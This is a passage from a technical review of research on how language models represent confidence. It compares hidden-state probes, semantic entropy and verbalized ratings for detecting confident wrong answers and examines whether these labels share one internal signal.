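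Podolak and Verma conclude that DeepSeek has no hidden confidence to report and must write out alternatives before it can summarise its uncertainty. As evidence, they gave only the reasoning text to a second model, GPT-4o-mini, and measured that model's uncertainty about the final answer. At about 3,400 tokens, this measure detected errors with an AUROC of 0.841, compared with 0.851 for DeepSeek's own rating.

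The reasoning text contains useful evidence, but the stronger conclusion doesn't follow. The two scores had a rank correlation of only 0.57, so they often ordered the answers differently despite being equally accurate. Podolak and Verma also did not examine hidden states, which could contain better information even when the rating is uninformative. Kumaran and colleagues found a state that influenced Gemma 3's ratings even when the model wrote no reasoning. The findings are compatible if a model forms an assessment with or without written reasoning, and reasoning makes that assessment more accurate.

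It is unclear how far the benefit of reasoning extends. Kumaran tested Qwen 3 235B with and without reasoning. With reasoning, the AUROC of its phrase ratings for correctness rose from 0.65 to 0.70 on MMLU-Pro but fell from 0.56 to 0.54 on SimpleQA. The settings and question sets were not identical, and Kumaran did not force the model to reason for longer. Still, the SimpleQA result suggests that reasoning does not always improve ratings of factual answers.

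Reasoning also changes where a probe can find the label, because the hidden state at the end of the prompt comes before any reasoning. Kumaran and colleagues found that probes on Magistral predicted the rating better as the reasoning went on. The probes did best at the last reasoning token, about as well as at the line break after the answer.

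## Wrong answers given with certainty

Suppose all ten sampled answers to the bridge question name architect A, who did not design the bridge. The semantic entropy is zero, so the model is fully confident according to the entropy label. P(IK) and correctness are also zero, but on their scales zero means the model has no chance of being right. Supporters of each kind of label think the other kind mislabels the question.

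Defenders of the entropy label point out that the model's output shows no uncertainty, so a low confidence score would reflect whether the answer is true rather than the state of the model. Defenders of the correctness label reply that the entropy label gives its highest confidence scores to the most harmful errors, which are so harmful because nothing about them prompts a user to check.

Which label makes the better probe depends on the model's hidden states as well as on how confidence is defined, because a probe always gives the same output for the same hidden state. If the hidden states are alike when the model repeats a false answer and when it repeats a true one, no label will train a probe to separate the two cases. If they differ, a correctness label trains the probe to use the difference, while an entropy label trains it to ignore it.

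### The floor under the error rate

Suppose a model's samples all agree on 60 of 100 questions, so the entropy is zero, and 12 of those 60 answers are wrong. On the other 40 questions the samples differ, and 24 answers are wrong. A system that answers only when entropy is at or below a threshold must give all 60 unanimous answers or none, because they all have zero entropy. If it gives only those 60, its error rate is 12/60, or 20%. A looser threshold adds answers from the other 40. If more than 20% of these are wrong at every level of entropy, the error rate rises, reaching 36% when the system answers everything. In that case, no threshold brings the error rate below 20% unless the system answers nothing.

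AUROC can hide this problem. Even if entropy ordered the other 40 answers no better than chance, its AUROC over all 100 questions would be about 0.71, counting each tied pair as half.

A correctness probe can lower this rate if the hidden states differ between right and wrong answers. If the probe placed 9 of the 12 errors among its 20 lowest scores, withholding those 20 answers would leave 40 with 3 errors, a rate of 7.5%.

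More sampling can lower the floor a little. Some of the 12 errors may have zero entropy only because their ten samples happened to agree. For an answer that the model gives nine times in ten, the chance of full agreement falls to 0.5% with 50 samples. An error that the model always makes will still have zero entropy, however many samples are drawn.

### Entropy and correctness in four models

Phillips and colleagues call this limit a risk floor. They tested it in the four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters whose probe results appeared earlier. For each question, each model generated one answer at temperature 0.1 for grading and ten at temperature 1 for computing semantic entropy. The table gives AUROCs for detecting wrong answers on TriviaQA and the rank correlation between semantic entropy and the probe's risk score. The combined score is explained below.

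| Model | Semantic entropy | Correctness probe | Combined | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.884 | 0.813 | 0.863 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.844 | 0.888 | 0.910 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.752 | 0.752 | 0.785 | 0.34 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.823 | 0.750 | 0.796 | 0.50 |

Entropy did better for Llama and Ministral, while the probe did better for Qwen. Many of Qwen's answers had zero entropy, but the probe gave them a wide range of risk scores, often with higher scores for the wrong answers.

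Phillips and colleagues infer from the moderate correlations that the two scores capture different aspects of uncertainty. But noise in either score would also lower the correlation, so a better test is whether using both improves the results. The researchers combined the entropy score and the probe's estimated chance of an error in a logistic regression fitted on the training questions. They also tried two scores that take less compute in place of sampled entropy: the average negative log-likelihood of the answer's tokens, and the output of a semantic entropy probe.

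The clearest case of a risk floor was Ministral on BioASQ. When Phillips and colleagues ranked its answers by any of the entropy-based scores, the error rate stayed above 15% unless the system answered very few questions. Adding the correctness probe lowered this floor. Sampled entropy alone had a slightly higher AUROC than the combination (0.811 against 0.791), but the combination gave a better trade-off between errors and questions answered. This is possible because AUROC weighs every part of the ranking equally, while a cautious system gives only the answers ranked safest.

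They also checked whether a system kept to an error rate chosen in advance. For each target α from 5% to 30%, they set the loosest threshold that met the target on one group of questions, then measured the actual error rate R on another:

target calibration error = average of |R(α) − α| over the targets

For Ministral on BioASQ, adding the probe reduced this from 0.187 to 0.070 for token likelihood, from 0.100 to 0.069 for the entropy probe, and from 0.071 to 0.061 for sampled entropy. The last improvement is small, and each group had only 150 questions. If a system answers 40 of them, one error changes its error rate by 2.5 points.

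Phillips and colleagues write that adding the correctness probe consistently improved AUROC over the entropy-based scores alone, but their detailed results do not support this for sampled semantic entropy. The combination had a lower AUROC in seven of the twelve pairings of model and collection, including all three for Llama and all three for Ministral. It raised the average AUROC on TriviaQA but lowered it on BioASQ and MedicalQA. The case for combining is stronger when the entropy score also comes from a probe, since adding the correctness probe then raised AUROC in nine of the twelve pairings. The three exceptions were all on BioASQ. Both probes read the same hidden state, so once they are trained, this combination needs no extra sampling.

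Phillips and colleagues recognise MedicalQA as an exception, because neither the correctness probe nor the combined score reliably brought error rates closer to their targets there. The models answered only 17% to 23% of its questions correctly, and the researchers suggest that low accuracy makes the probe harder to calibrate. The scoring rule adds to the difficulty, because a system that declines every question makes no errors but is assigned the model's error rate on all questions. Gemma's combined score ranked MedicalQA answers much better than entropy did (0.789 against 0.701), but its target calibration error was worse (0.657 against 0.519) and about the same as the rule would give a system that declined every question.

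Ministral's result on MedicalQA probably has a different cause. Entropy alone scored 0.772 and the correctness probe 0.569, and combining them gave only 0.628. A well-fitted combination should have given the weaker score little weight. But Phillips and colleagues fitted the combination on the same 700 questions they used to train the probe, and the probe's scores look more accurate on those questions than on new ones. They call this bias mild. The 14-point drop from entropy alone suggests that it was sometimes large, and fitting the combination on scores for questions the probe wasn't trained on would remove it.

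They tested only short answers and small models, and they warn that larger models may fail in other ways. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) suggests that scale will not remove the problem. It counts an error as self-consistent if 15 samples at temperature 0.5 all have the same meaning as the wrong greedy answer. It covers nine Qwen and Llama models released in 2024, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, tested on TriviaQA and SciQ. Errors that varied between samples became much rarer as the models grew, while self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly. A larger share of the larger models' errors therefore could not be detected from entropy.

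### How a model comes to be certain and wrong

A model may give a wrong answer with certainty because it learned something false, because it failed to retrieve something true, or because a document in its prompt misled it. The argument for labeling that answer as low confidence depends on the cause.

Defenders of entropy as a measure of confidence are right that a model that has learned a popular misconception has no uncertainty to detect. The correctness label then contains information that isn't in the model, so a probe can predict the label only from indirect signs, such as whether the question is of a kind that tends to attract misconceptions.

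Retrieval errors are harder to reconcile with the entropy label. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) studied wrong answers to questions the model could answer. They selected questions that a model got right six times out of six, once with greedy decoding and five times with sampling, and asked them again after an introduction in a different style. In one version a child asks for help with a school project, and in another two students prepare for a test, with some deliberate spelling mistakes. Some answers changed from right to wrong. They measured certainty by the probability of the answer's first token, its lead over the next most likely token, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones.

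Between 10% and 40% of the errors were above the certainty threshold. Tuning a model to follow instructions made its errors more confident. About 20% of errors from the basic version of Mistral 7B had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, while about 20% of those from the tuned version had one of at least 0.9. The same questions produced confident errors under both introductions more often than chance would predict. For Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA, 27% of the questions that produced a confident error under either introduction did so under both. Randomly chosen sets of errors of the same size overlapped by less than 4%.

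A low label for these answers describes something about the model as well as the world, because the model has the right answer and is not giving it. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) tested this explanation by adding a vector to the hidden states that points from wrong answers towards right ones and supplies no new facts. On TriviaQA, this corrected 13% to 21% of errors on questions that the model had answered correctly under the plain prompt, but only 5% to 7% of errors on questions that it had never answered correctly. These tests included uncertain errors as well as confident ones. The vector also left most errors uncorrected in both groups of questions, so the result is better evidence of a difference between the groups than of what the model knows in any single case.

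The third cause is a misleading document. Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2025), in *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, had a language model rewrite the supporting passages for 3,000 questions to contain plausible falsehoods. They sampled 15 answers per question from three models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, with no passage, the original passage or the false one. With the false passages, the share of correct answers was close to zero for many questions. In one example, the false passage said that "Oliver Trump" had won the 2024 US election. Qwen2.5-7B named him as president, and its tokens had higher raw scores than when it answered "Joe Biden" without a passage.

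Zhou and colleagues also looked at questions that a model mostly answered correctly until it saw the false passage, and found that its uncertainty stayed low when its answers became wrong. They measured this by averaging the uncertainty of the most certain tokens in each answer, which is a weak test because even a doubtful answer usually contains a few predictable words. The shift towards wrong answers is more convincing evidence of certainty, although answers can all be wrong without agreeing with each other.

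The correctness label depends on what the developer wants from the system. If a model accurately summarises a false document, its answer is correct when the user asked what the document says and wrong when the user asked what is true. The reference answer has to match the user's request, or the probe will learn to treat accurate summaries as errors.

### Whether hidden states reveal the error

In 2025 and 2026, several groups tested whether a correctness probe can detect confident errors, and their conclusions conflict. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that hidden states show whether a model is recalling something, not whether the result is true. A model associates Barack Obama with Chicago because the two names often appear together. That association leads to the right answer when the model is asked where he studied and a wrong one when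 it is asked where he was born. If the internal process is the same in both cases, a probe has little information for telling the right answer from the wrong one.

To test this, Cheang and colleagues had Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B complete 12,293 factual statements. They then blocked each model's attention to the name of the subject and measured how much the next-token probabilities changed. If the change for a wrong answer was larger than the average change for correct answers, they called the error associated, meaning that it relied on something the model had learned about the subject. They called the other errors unassociated.

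Probes on the hidden state at the end of the prompt separated correct answers from unassociated errors with AUROCs of 0.93 for Llama and 0.92 for Mistral, but the figures fell to 0.69 and 0.63 for associated errors. The AUROCs for token probability fell from 0.86 and 0.89 to 0.49 and 0.46, no better than guessing. Associated errors were also more common for well-known subjects. In Llama, they made up 14% of answers about the most popular subjects and 1% of answers about the least popular. A probe that detects only weak recall will therefore miss many errors on the subjects people ask about most.

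Two other studies used repeated sampling to define confident errors, and their probes performed better. The table compares AUROCs on the hard cases in all three studies.

| Study | Errors tested | Correctness probe | Signal from the model's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheang and colleagues | Associated errors on facts | 0.63 to 0.69 | 0.46 to 0.49 (token probability) |
| Tan and colleagues | Same wrong answer in all 15 samples, trivia and science | 0.75 to 0.86 | 0.36 to 0.54 (semantic entropy) |
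| Wang | All 8 samples agree with the wrong answer, company filings | 0.70 to 0.77 | 0.55 to 0.62 (best single signal) |

Tan and colleagues trained a small non-linear network on the last token's hidden state. Self-consistent errors were clearly harder for it to detect than errors that varied between samples, on which it scored 0.86 to 0.96. When they trained it on TriviaQA and tested it on SciQ, or the reverse, it scored 0.69 to 0.79 on self-consistent errors.

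Wang (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, gave three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters excerpts from company filings and asked them to calculate figures such as growth rates. The models wrote out their reasoning first. On FinQA, the larger of two question sets, between 15% and 23% of the unanimous answers were wrong. A linear probe that averaged the hidden states over the whole written answer did better than the best output signal by 0.13 to 0.15 in all three models. On the smaller set, TAT-QA, the probe's lead was 0.06 to 0.12, but each model made only 44 to 74 confident errors, so two of the three leads could be due to chance.

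The way each group selected its cases affects these scores. Cheang and colleagues required associated errors, but not correct answers, to show strong reliance on the subject. A probe could therefore score above 0.5 by treating weak reliance as a sign of correctness, which would strengthen their conclusion that probes do not detect truth. The comparison by Tan and colleagues has a similar weakness, because the errors had to be unanimous but the correct answers did not. Treating low entropy as a sign of error would have scored between 0.46 and 0.64. Their probes scored higher, so this shortcut can't explain the whole result. Wang removed the problem by comparing unanimous errors with unanimous correct answers.

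Wang's result is the best evidence that hidden states hold information about confident errors, but it does not show that the model represents its answer as wrong. A probe applied at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, scored 0.70 to 0.73 on the FinQA cases, so much of the signal must concern which questions are difficult. Wang also trained a probe on a copy of one model with random weights. That probe scored 0.625 on a sample of all answers by using surface features of the text, and the probes on the trained models scored only 0.08 to 0.14 higher.

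The probe had its largest advantage on wrong calculations and wrong signs, where it scored 0.70 to 0.81, compared with 0.47 to 0.61 for a combination of the output signals. In these cases the mistake may be visible in the written reasoning, for example if the model divides by the wrong year's figure. Wang did not test a detector that reads the text, so it is unclear whether the hidden states contained any information that a careful reader would have missed. The probes' scores also fell by 0.07 to 0.16 when Wang trained them on one question set and tested them on the other, and were usually lower than those of the output signals in that test.

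These results probably differ from those of Cheang and colleagues partly because Cheang and colleagues took the hidden state before the answer. Taking it after the answer raised Wang's scores by about 0.04 in two of the three models. The tasks also differ. Recalling a city takes one step, and a false association can look just like a true one, whereas a long calculation has more places where something unusual can appear.

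How much a probe adds also depends on which answers a study includes. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) added a model's hidden states to the combined information from its output. Over all answers, this raised AUROC by only about 0.004 on open-ended questions and 0.039 on multiple-choice questions. In Wang's results on FinQA, the probe led a trained combination of output signals by 0.02 to 0.08 over all answers, but by 0.11 to 0.16 among the unanimous ones. Output signals already catch many of the errors that come with visible doubt, so a correctness label is most useful for answers that an entropy label marks as safe.

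Tan and colleagues found a larger improvement by using a second model. Models tend to make different confident errors. When Qwen2.5-14B repeated a wrong answer, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time. The researchers passed each question and answer through a second model, trained a correctness probe on its hidden states, and averaged the two probes' scores with a weight chosen on validation data. This raised the AUROC for self-consistent errors to between 0.81 and 0.93. For answers by Qwen2.5-7B to science questions, the best weight on the second model was 85% for Llama 3.1 70B and 100% for Qwen2.5-72B. At 100%, the score doesn't use the hidden states of the model that wrote the answer, so it can't measure that model's confidence, even though its training label is still correctness.

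## Whether the labels share one internal signal

Probes trained on different labels give different readings of the same answer. The model may compute a single assessment of its answer, which each label captures imperfectly, or it may have several separate states that researchers all call confidence. The distinction matters to a developer who wants to combine labels. Averaging the readings cancels some of their errors if they all measure one state, but if they measure several, the average mixes different quantities and is hard to interpret.

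### Separate directions for accuracy and stated confidence

Miao and Ungar argue that accuracy and verbalized confidence correspond to separate internal states. They studied Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B on four datasets covering mathematics, trivia, general knowledge and common misconceptions. Their accuracy label was P(IK), the share of 50 sampled answers that were correct. They took the hidden state for P(IK) at the end of a prompt that asked only for a solution, and the hidden state for verbalized confidence at the end of a prompt that asked for a rating and told the model not to solve the problem.

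In the version of Qwen2.5 7B without post-training, ridge probes reached a test R² of 0.55 for accuracy and 0.85 for verbalized confidence, so a linear probe could read both. The researchers then compared the two probes' weights using cosine similarity:

cosine = w₁·w₂ / (‖w₁‖ ‖w₂‖)

The cosine similarity between two probes' weights is 1 when the weights point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. Miao and Ungar found that it stayed below 0.04 at every layer. They conclude that the model contains information about when it is likely to be wrong but does not use this information when it states its confidence.

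They also subtracted the average hidden state for low-confidence cases from the average for high-confidence cases, did the same for low and high accuracy, and took the cosine between the two resulting directions. When the model only rated its confidence, the cosine rose to +0.26 at layer 21. When it had to rate its confidence and solve the problem in the same prompt, the cosine was negative at every layer and reached −0.63 at layer 15.

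Miao and Ungar call this change "reasoning contamination" and suggest that working on a problem disturbs the model's assessment of it. This explanation is doubtful because they took the hidden states at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. Their combined prompt also asks for the rating before the solution. The change must therefore come from the instructions or from something the model does to prepare for solving the problem. The two extreme values also come from different layers, so the contrast at any one layer may be smaller.

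### Steering the rating towards the probe

If the model can estimate its accuracy but does not report that estimate, a developer could correct its reported confidence. Miao and Ungar did this by steering. They asked for confidence ratings under eleven versions of the prompt. Ten of these added a note, such as a warning to be very cautious or encouragement to trust its own reasoning. For each question, they subtracted the average hidden state for ratings below 0.25 from the average for ratings above 0.75, then averaged these differences over all questions to get a steering vector. Adding the vector raised the ratings and subtracting it lowered them. On mathematics problems, Llama's average rating went from 18% with strong negative steering to 86% with strong positive steering.

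The correction starts with a probe's prediction of the model's chance of solving the problem, which the researchers calibrate on validation questions. If the calibrated prediction is 40%, they steer the model at the strength that made its ratings on the validation questions average 40%. On mathematics problems, this reduced the calibration error from 14.9 to 3.7 points for Llama, from 35.1 to 3.3 for Mistral and from 36.0 to 10.7 for Qwen. The paper describes the improvement as four- to sevenfold, but these figures show improvements of 3.4 to 10.6 times. Each steered rating is an average of 50 generated ratings, so a single generated rating would be less reliable.

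The correction works whether or not the model has a shared confidence signal, because the probe supplies the target and the steering imposes it on the ratings. The same procedure could make the ratings follow an unrelated number, such as one from a weather forecast. The correction shows that accuracy can be read from one hidden state and that ratings can be changed through another. The researchers also built the steering vector in a way that separates it from accuracy. Each comparison is within one question, so the vector reflects the effect of the added notes and leaves out differences in difficulty between questions, which are what the accuracy label measures.

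### Why the angle between the weights does not settle it

Two probes can have weights at right angles and still give similar scores. Write the scores as s₁ = w₁·h + b₁ and s₂ = w₂·h + b₂, and let Σ be the covariance matrix of the hidden states, which records how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. Then

correlation(s₁, s₂) = w₁ᵀΣw₂ / √(w₁ᵀΣw₁ × w₂ᵀΣw₂)

The cosine is the same formula without Σ. The two are equal for every pair of probes only if all coordinates have the same variance and are uncorrelated, and hidden states are far from meeting those conditions.

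Suppose a hidden state has only two features, each with a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.8. If one probe has weights (1, 0) and the other has weights (0, 1), the cosine between the weights is zero, but the scores correlate at 0.8 because each score equals one of the features. If the weights are instead (1, 0) and (−0.8, 1), the cosine is −0.62 and the scores are uncorrelated.

The second method, which subtracts averages, can give a different result. If hidden states are roughly normally distributed, the difference between the averages for high and low scores points along Σw instead of w. For the first pair of probes, these directions are (1, 0.8) and (0.8, 1), with a cosine of 0.98, so the two scores look almost identical by this method even though they look unrelated when probe weights are compared. This may partly explain why Miao and Ungar found a cosine near zero between probe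 weights but +0.26 between differences of averages. Their two probes also used hidden states from separate prompts, while the second method compared directions within one prompt.

The objection also applies to other results of this kind. Kumaran reports that, in Gemma, the direction for correctness was roughly at right angles to the direction for the later decision to stand by an answer. This alone does not show that the corresponding scores are unrelated.

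Miao and Ungar anticipated part of the problem and ran four further tests in an appendix, using the same hidden states for both labels. They extracted ten directions that predicted accuracy and ten that predicted verbalized confidence. In one test, the angles between the two sets were about as large as those between random sets. In another, they removed one set from the hidden states, and probes could still predict the other label with 72% to 99% of the original R². Neither test rules out correlated scores. In the two-feature example, removing the first feature does not change the second probe's score, although the two probes' scores correlate at 0.8.

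The other two tests are much more informative than the angle because they use the covariance. The researchers took five directions from each set and looked for the pair of scores, one from each set, with the highest correlation. That correlation was 0.40 at the best layer and between 0.23 and 0.36 at most others. They also tried to predict each label from the other label's directions, and the R² never exceeded 0.056. In the two-feature example, it would have been 0.64. These results support the claim that accuracy and stated confidence have little in common in these models.

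They still don't show that the model keeps two separate assessments of itself. If two probes predicted their labels perfectly, their scores would be exactly as correlated as the labels. If a model's ratings have little to do with its accuracy, the two probes' scores will be nearly unrelated, however the model computes the ratings. The result may mostly reflect how poorly small models' ratings track their accuracy.

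### Confidence and the decision to abstain

The case for a shared source comes from a study of when models decline to answer. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave 1,000 four-option questions from SimpleQA to GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter model and an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model. In the first of four phases, the models had to choose an answer. The researchers recorded the chosen option's probability, calibrated with a fitted temperature, and asked for a rating in a separate prompt.

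The second phase added a fifth option, to abstain. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions, and its accuracy on the rest was 69.1%, up from 63.7% when it had to answer everything. Its calibrated token probability from the first phase predicted when it would abstain. At a probability of 77%, GPT-4o was about equally likely to answer or abstain. This probability affected abstention roughly ten times as much as the question's difficulty, its topic and wording, or how easily a Wikipedia search turned up related text.

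In the fourth phase, the prompt told the model to abstain if its confidence was below a stated threshold, which ranged from 0% to 100%. GPT-4o's decisions depended about equally on the threshold and on its token probability from the first phase. It abstained more often than instructed. When its calibrated probability was 80%, it abstained half the time even with a threshold of 46%.

The third phase, the steering experiment, used only Gemma. The researchers computed a steering vector as the difference between the average hidden states for two groups of correct answers, one in which the best option had a much higher probability than abstaining and one in which the gap was small. Gemma abstained on 28% of questions without steering, 66.5% with the strongest steering towards low confidence and 7.0% with the strongest steering towards high confidence. Kumaran and colleagues attribute 67% of this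 effect to a shift of probability from the abstention option to the answers, and 26% to a change in how the model uses its confidence to decide.

The effect is impressively large, but it is weaker evidence about confidence than the percentage breakdown suggests. The researchers built the vector from the gap between answering and abstaining, so we would expect it to change that gap. And because the model picks the most probable option, a shift of probability from abstaining to answering is nearly the same as the decision and can do little to explain it. A vector built from the first phase, when the models could not abstain, would have been a better test of whether confidence drives the choice.

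The ratings are more relevant to the question of shared signals. In all four models, verbalized confidence and token probability each helped predict abstention after the researchers had accounted for the other. The two measures correlated at only 0.3 to 0.4, so they were not interchangeable.

### One hidden state and two outputs

To find out where the two measures come from, Kumaran and colleagues trained ridge probes on Gemma's hidden states at the colon just before the answer, after the model had processed the question and all four options. The best layer gave an R² of 0.39 for verbalized confidence and 0.58 for calibrated token probability. At the end of the question, before the options, both R² values were close to zero.

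The hidden state explained 27% of the variance in the ratings beyond what token probability explained, and 45% of the variance in token probability beyond what the ratings explained. Adding either measure to the hidden state improved prediction of the other by less than 0.3%. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the hidden state contains one rich representation of confidence, and that ratings and token probabilities are "lossy readouts" of it, each losing some of the information.

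Half of this result follows from how the model works, because it computes the probabilities of the four options from the last layer's hidden state at that colon. But the model produced the rating later, in response to another prompt. The R² of 0.39 therefore shows that, before the model answered, its hidden state already contained information that predicts the rating.

The reported figures suggest that the two predictions overlap more than the researchers imply by calling them largely independent. Even if both labels reflected a single shared signal, noise in each would leave variance that the other couldn't explain. The table compares the reported figures with two simple cases and assumes that what the hidden state misses in one label is unrelated to what it misses in the other. The reported correlation of 0.35 follows from the R² values.

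| | Correlation between the labels | Extra variance explained in ratings | Extra variance explained in token probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared signal | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.35 |
| Reported for Gemma | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| Two unrelated signals | 0 | 0.39 | 0.58 |

The reported figures are closer to the case of one shared signal. Under the same assumption, the correlation between the two probes' scores is

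0.35 / √(0.39 × 0.58) ≈ 0.74

which is about twice the correlation between the labels themselves. This is only a rough estimate. A thousand questions are few for a probe with thousands of weights, so the R² values may be too low. If they were really 0.5 and 0.7, the correlation would be 0.59. The assumption itself rests on the finding that neither measure adds anything to the hidden state, and a ridge penalty can hide the contribution of one added number among thousands. Kumaran and colleagues could check the estimate directly by correlating the scores of the two probes.

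A probe on the hidden state predicted correctness poorly. Its AUROC was 0.59, slightly below the 0.62 that the paper gives for Gemma's token probability in the same comparison. (The paper gives the token probability's AUROC as 0.81 when describing calibration, and doesn't explain the difference.) Miao and Ungar's probe for accuracy did much better, but its task was easier in some ways, because the label was less noisy and the questions varied more in difficulty. SimpleQA questions are all hard, and a model that guesses among four options is right a quarter of the time.

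The two studies are compatible, since Kumaran and colleagues compared ratings with token probability and Miao and Ungar compared them with accuracy. A model could have one assessment that affects both its stated rating and the probability of its answer, and this assessment could be wrong about the model's accuracy. One representation can also contain two directions, because a hidden state has thousands of coordinates and can hold several partly related quantities. Kumaran and colleagues propose that the representation has two components, one tied to producing the answer and the other to evaluating it. Whether to call this one signal or two depends on how strongly the components are related, which varies with the pair of labels and probably with the model.

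### Four causes of disagreement

Two probes may disagree because their labels refer to different things, because at least one label is noisy, because the hidden states come from different positions or prompts, or because the probes learned cues from their datasets. Only the first cause is evidence for separate internal states, so researchers need experiments that rule out the other three.

Researchers can test whether the labels have different targets by training both probes on the same hidden states and changing only the label. Kumaran and colleagues did this in their study of how Gemma 3 forms its ratings. A more demanding test is to change something in the conversation and observe which measures change.

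In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) compared four measures of confidence over the course of a conversation. After the model answered a question, a scripted user asked again, agreed, or disagreed and offered another answer, which could be right or wrong. The measures were verbalized confidence, sequence likelihood, P(True) and the score of a probe trained to predict whether first answers were correct, then kept fixed. In Qwen2.5 7B, verbalized confidence fell as the conversation went on, even when accuracy didn't change, while likelihood often rose on the same turns. P(True) hardly moved unless the user pushed a wrong answer. When this persuaded the model to give up a correct answer, P(True) fell by 0.85 on average.

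The probe's score rose when the model changed a wrong answer to the right one, but it also rose when the model repeated a wrong answer. It rose on 79 of 80 questions that the model got wrong twice. The probe was trained on correctness labels, but it thus tracked whether the model kept its answer. On new questions, Tran found this only in Qwen2.5 7B, with some support from Llama 3 8B, and it did not hold in four other models.

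Measures that respond to different changes and disagree about the same conversation can still estimate one underlying confidence, although Tran argues that they cannot. Two thermometers can disagree because one is in the sun, and both still measure temperature. Similarly, if a model's ratings fall with every turn, whatever the evidence, the number of turns may be affecting the ratings but not the assessment behind them. The experiment shows that the measures are not interchangeable. Showing that they have no common source would require removing such disturbances and finding that the measures no longer correlate.

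Noise makes labels look less related than they are. If the errors in two labels are independent, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability₁ × reliability₂)

where a label's reliability is the correlation between two separate collections of it. Gemma's ratings of the same answers correlated at 0.63 between runs. If another label had a reliability of 0.9 and the true correlation were 1, the observed correlation would be only 0.75. The experiment that isolates this cause is to collect every label twice and divide by the square root.

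Some ratings are so unstable that the correction would be meaningless. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) asked five Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters for their confidence in three formats: a number from 0 to 100, one of five phrases, and a choice between answering and passing, with a penalty for wrong answers. The rank correlations between formats were 0.13, 0.25 and −0.07, all below the minimum of 0.60 they had set in advance. The number was 90 or higher in 87% of cases, yet the models passed on 27% of those questions. The disagreement may come from random noise, or the formats may draw on different judgements. Asking twice in the same format would distinguish these explanations. If the repeats agree with each other but not with the other format, the formats measure different things.

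Two probes with the same label can also differ because of position or prompt, as Kale found with correctness probes before and after the answer. Miao and Ungar's main comparison changed both the label and the prompt, so it doesn't show which was responsible. To distinguish their effects, researchers would record hidden states under both prompts for every question and train four probes, one for each label under each prompt. If the two accuracy probes differ from each other as much as they differ from the verbalized confidence probes, the prompt is the main cause.

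Miao and Ungar's appendix contains weak evidence that the prompt has a large effect. When they used the same hidden states for both labels, the accuracy directions explained only 17% to 28% of the variance beyond what the confidence directions could explain, compared with up to 55% for the probe in the main analysis. But they also compressed the hidden states to 200 dimensions, which may account for some of the drop.

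Dataset cues can make two probes agree or disagree even when neither reads the model's assessment of a particular answer. If a correctness probe has learned that sports questions are hard, and a ratings probe has learned that the model gives high ratings on sports questions, they will disagree about every sports question. Ghosh and colleagues trained probes to predict high or low semantic entropy from the end of the prompt. To test for dataset cues, they compared these probes with a classifier that used only word frequencies in the question. On factual questions, the probes reached an AUROC of 0.65 in the first few layers, but did no better there than the word-frequency classifier in nine of eleven pairings of model and question set. Probes on later layers beat the classifier by 0.04 to 0.13, though part of this margin is luck, because the researchers picked the best of 21 depths on the same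 questions they used for scoring.

The same study shows how cues can create agreement. Across all models and question sets, verbalized confidence and the probe's score had a rank correlation of 0.09. This rose to 0.83 after the researchers calibrated both measures separately for each pairing of model and question set. Calibration moved both measures towards the model's average accuracy on each set, so both were high for easy sets and low for hard ones. The correlation of 0.83 therefore mostly reflects differences in difficulty between question sets, and isn't strong evidence that the two labels share a signal.

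When a label describes a single answer, researchers can remove these cues by comparing answers to the same question. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) does this for diffusion language models, which refine a whole text over several passes instead of writing it from left to right. Its probes compare successful and failed attempts at a problem after subtracting the average hidden state for that problem, and all attempts at one problem stay in the same data split. A probe can't use a problem's difficulty to separate these attempts, because the difficulty is the same for all of them. Semantic entropy and P(IK) can't be tested this way, since they have a single value for each question. For them, the best available check is the comparison with an outside forecaster that reads only the text.

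### A more general signal

If the labels share a source, that source might not be specific to question answering. In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) looked for a signal of whether a model is on track to reach its goal, whatever the goal is. They named it after the value function in reinforcement learning, which estimates how much reward will follow from the current situation.

The researchers built the axis for Qwen3 8B from 300 invented conversations in which a player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as including a dash, and learns only whether each attempt succeeded. They took the next paragraph after the player worked out the rule and subtracted the average hidden state before the rule was satisfied from the average after it. The resulting direction separated the two parts of a paragraph with an AUROC above 0.95 for rules not used to build it. Because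 the part after the rule is satisfied always comes later in the paragraph, some of this separation could reflect position in the text, and testing on new rules would not reveal it.

The results on other tasks are harder to explain by position. The researchers had Qwen solve competition mathematics problems, then asked it many times whether its answer was correct. Projecting the hidden states just before the reply onto the axis predicted whether it would mostly say yes, with an AUROC above 0.75. Steering towards high value made "yes" more common, but made it less common when the question was whether the answer was incorrect. It also made the model less likely to stop and revise its reasoning, while steering towards low value had the opposite effect. In programming tasks, high-value steering produced shorter solutions with fewer comments. A single direction thus affects both the rating and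 the behaviour expected to go with it, which is consistent with a shared source for verbalized confidence and commitment.

The evidence connecting the axis to correctness is weaker. Jiang and colleagues placed correct and damaged programs in the model's response and found that the correct ones had higher value. The difference was clear when they shuffled the lines and smaller for real bugs and syntax errors. But it was also clear when they only replaced the variable names with single letters, which leaves a program correct. The axis may therefore respond to how orderly or familiar the code looks.

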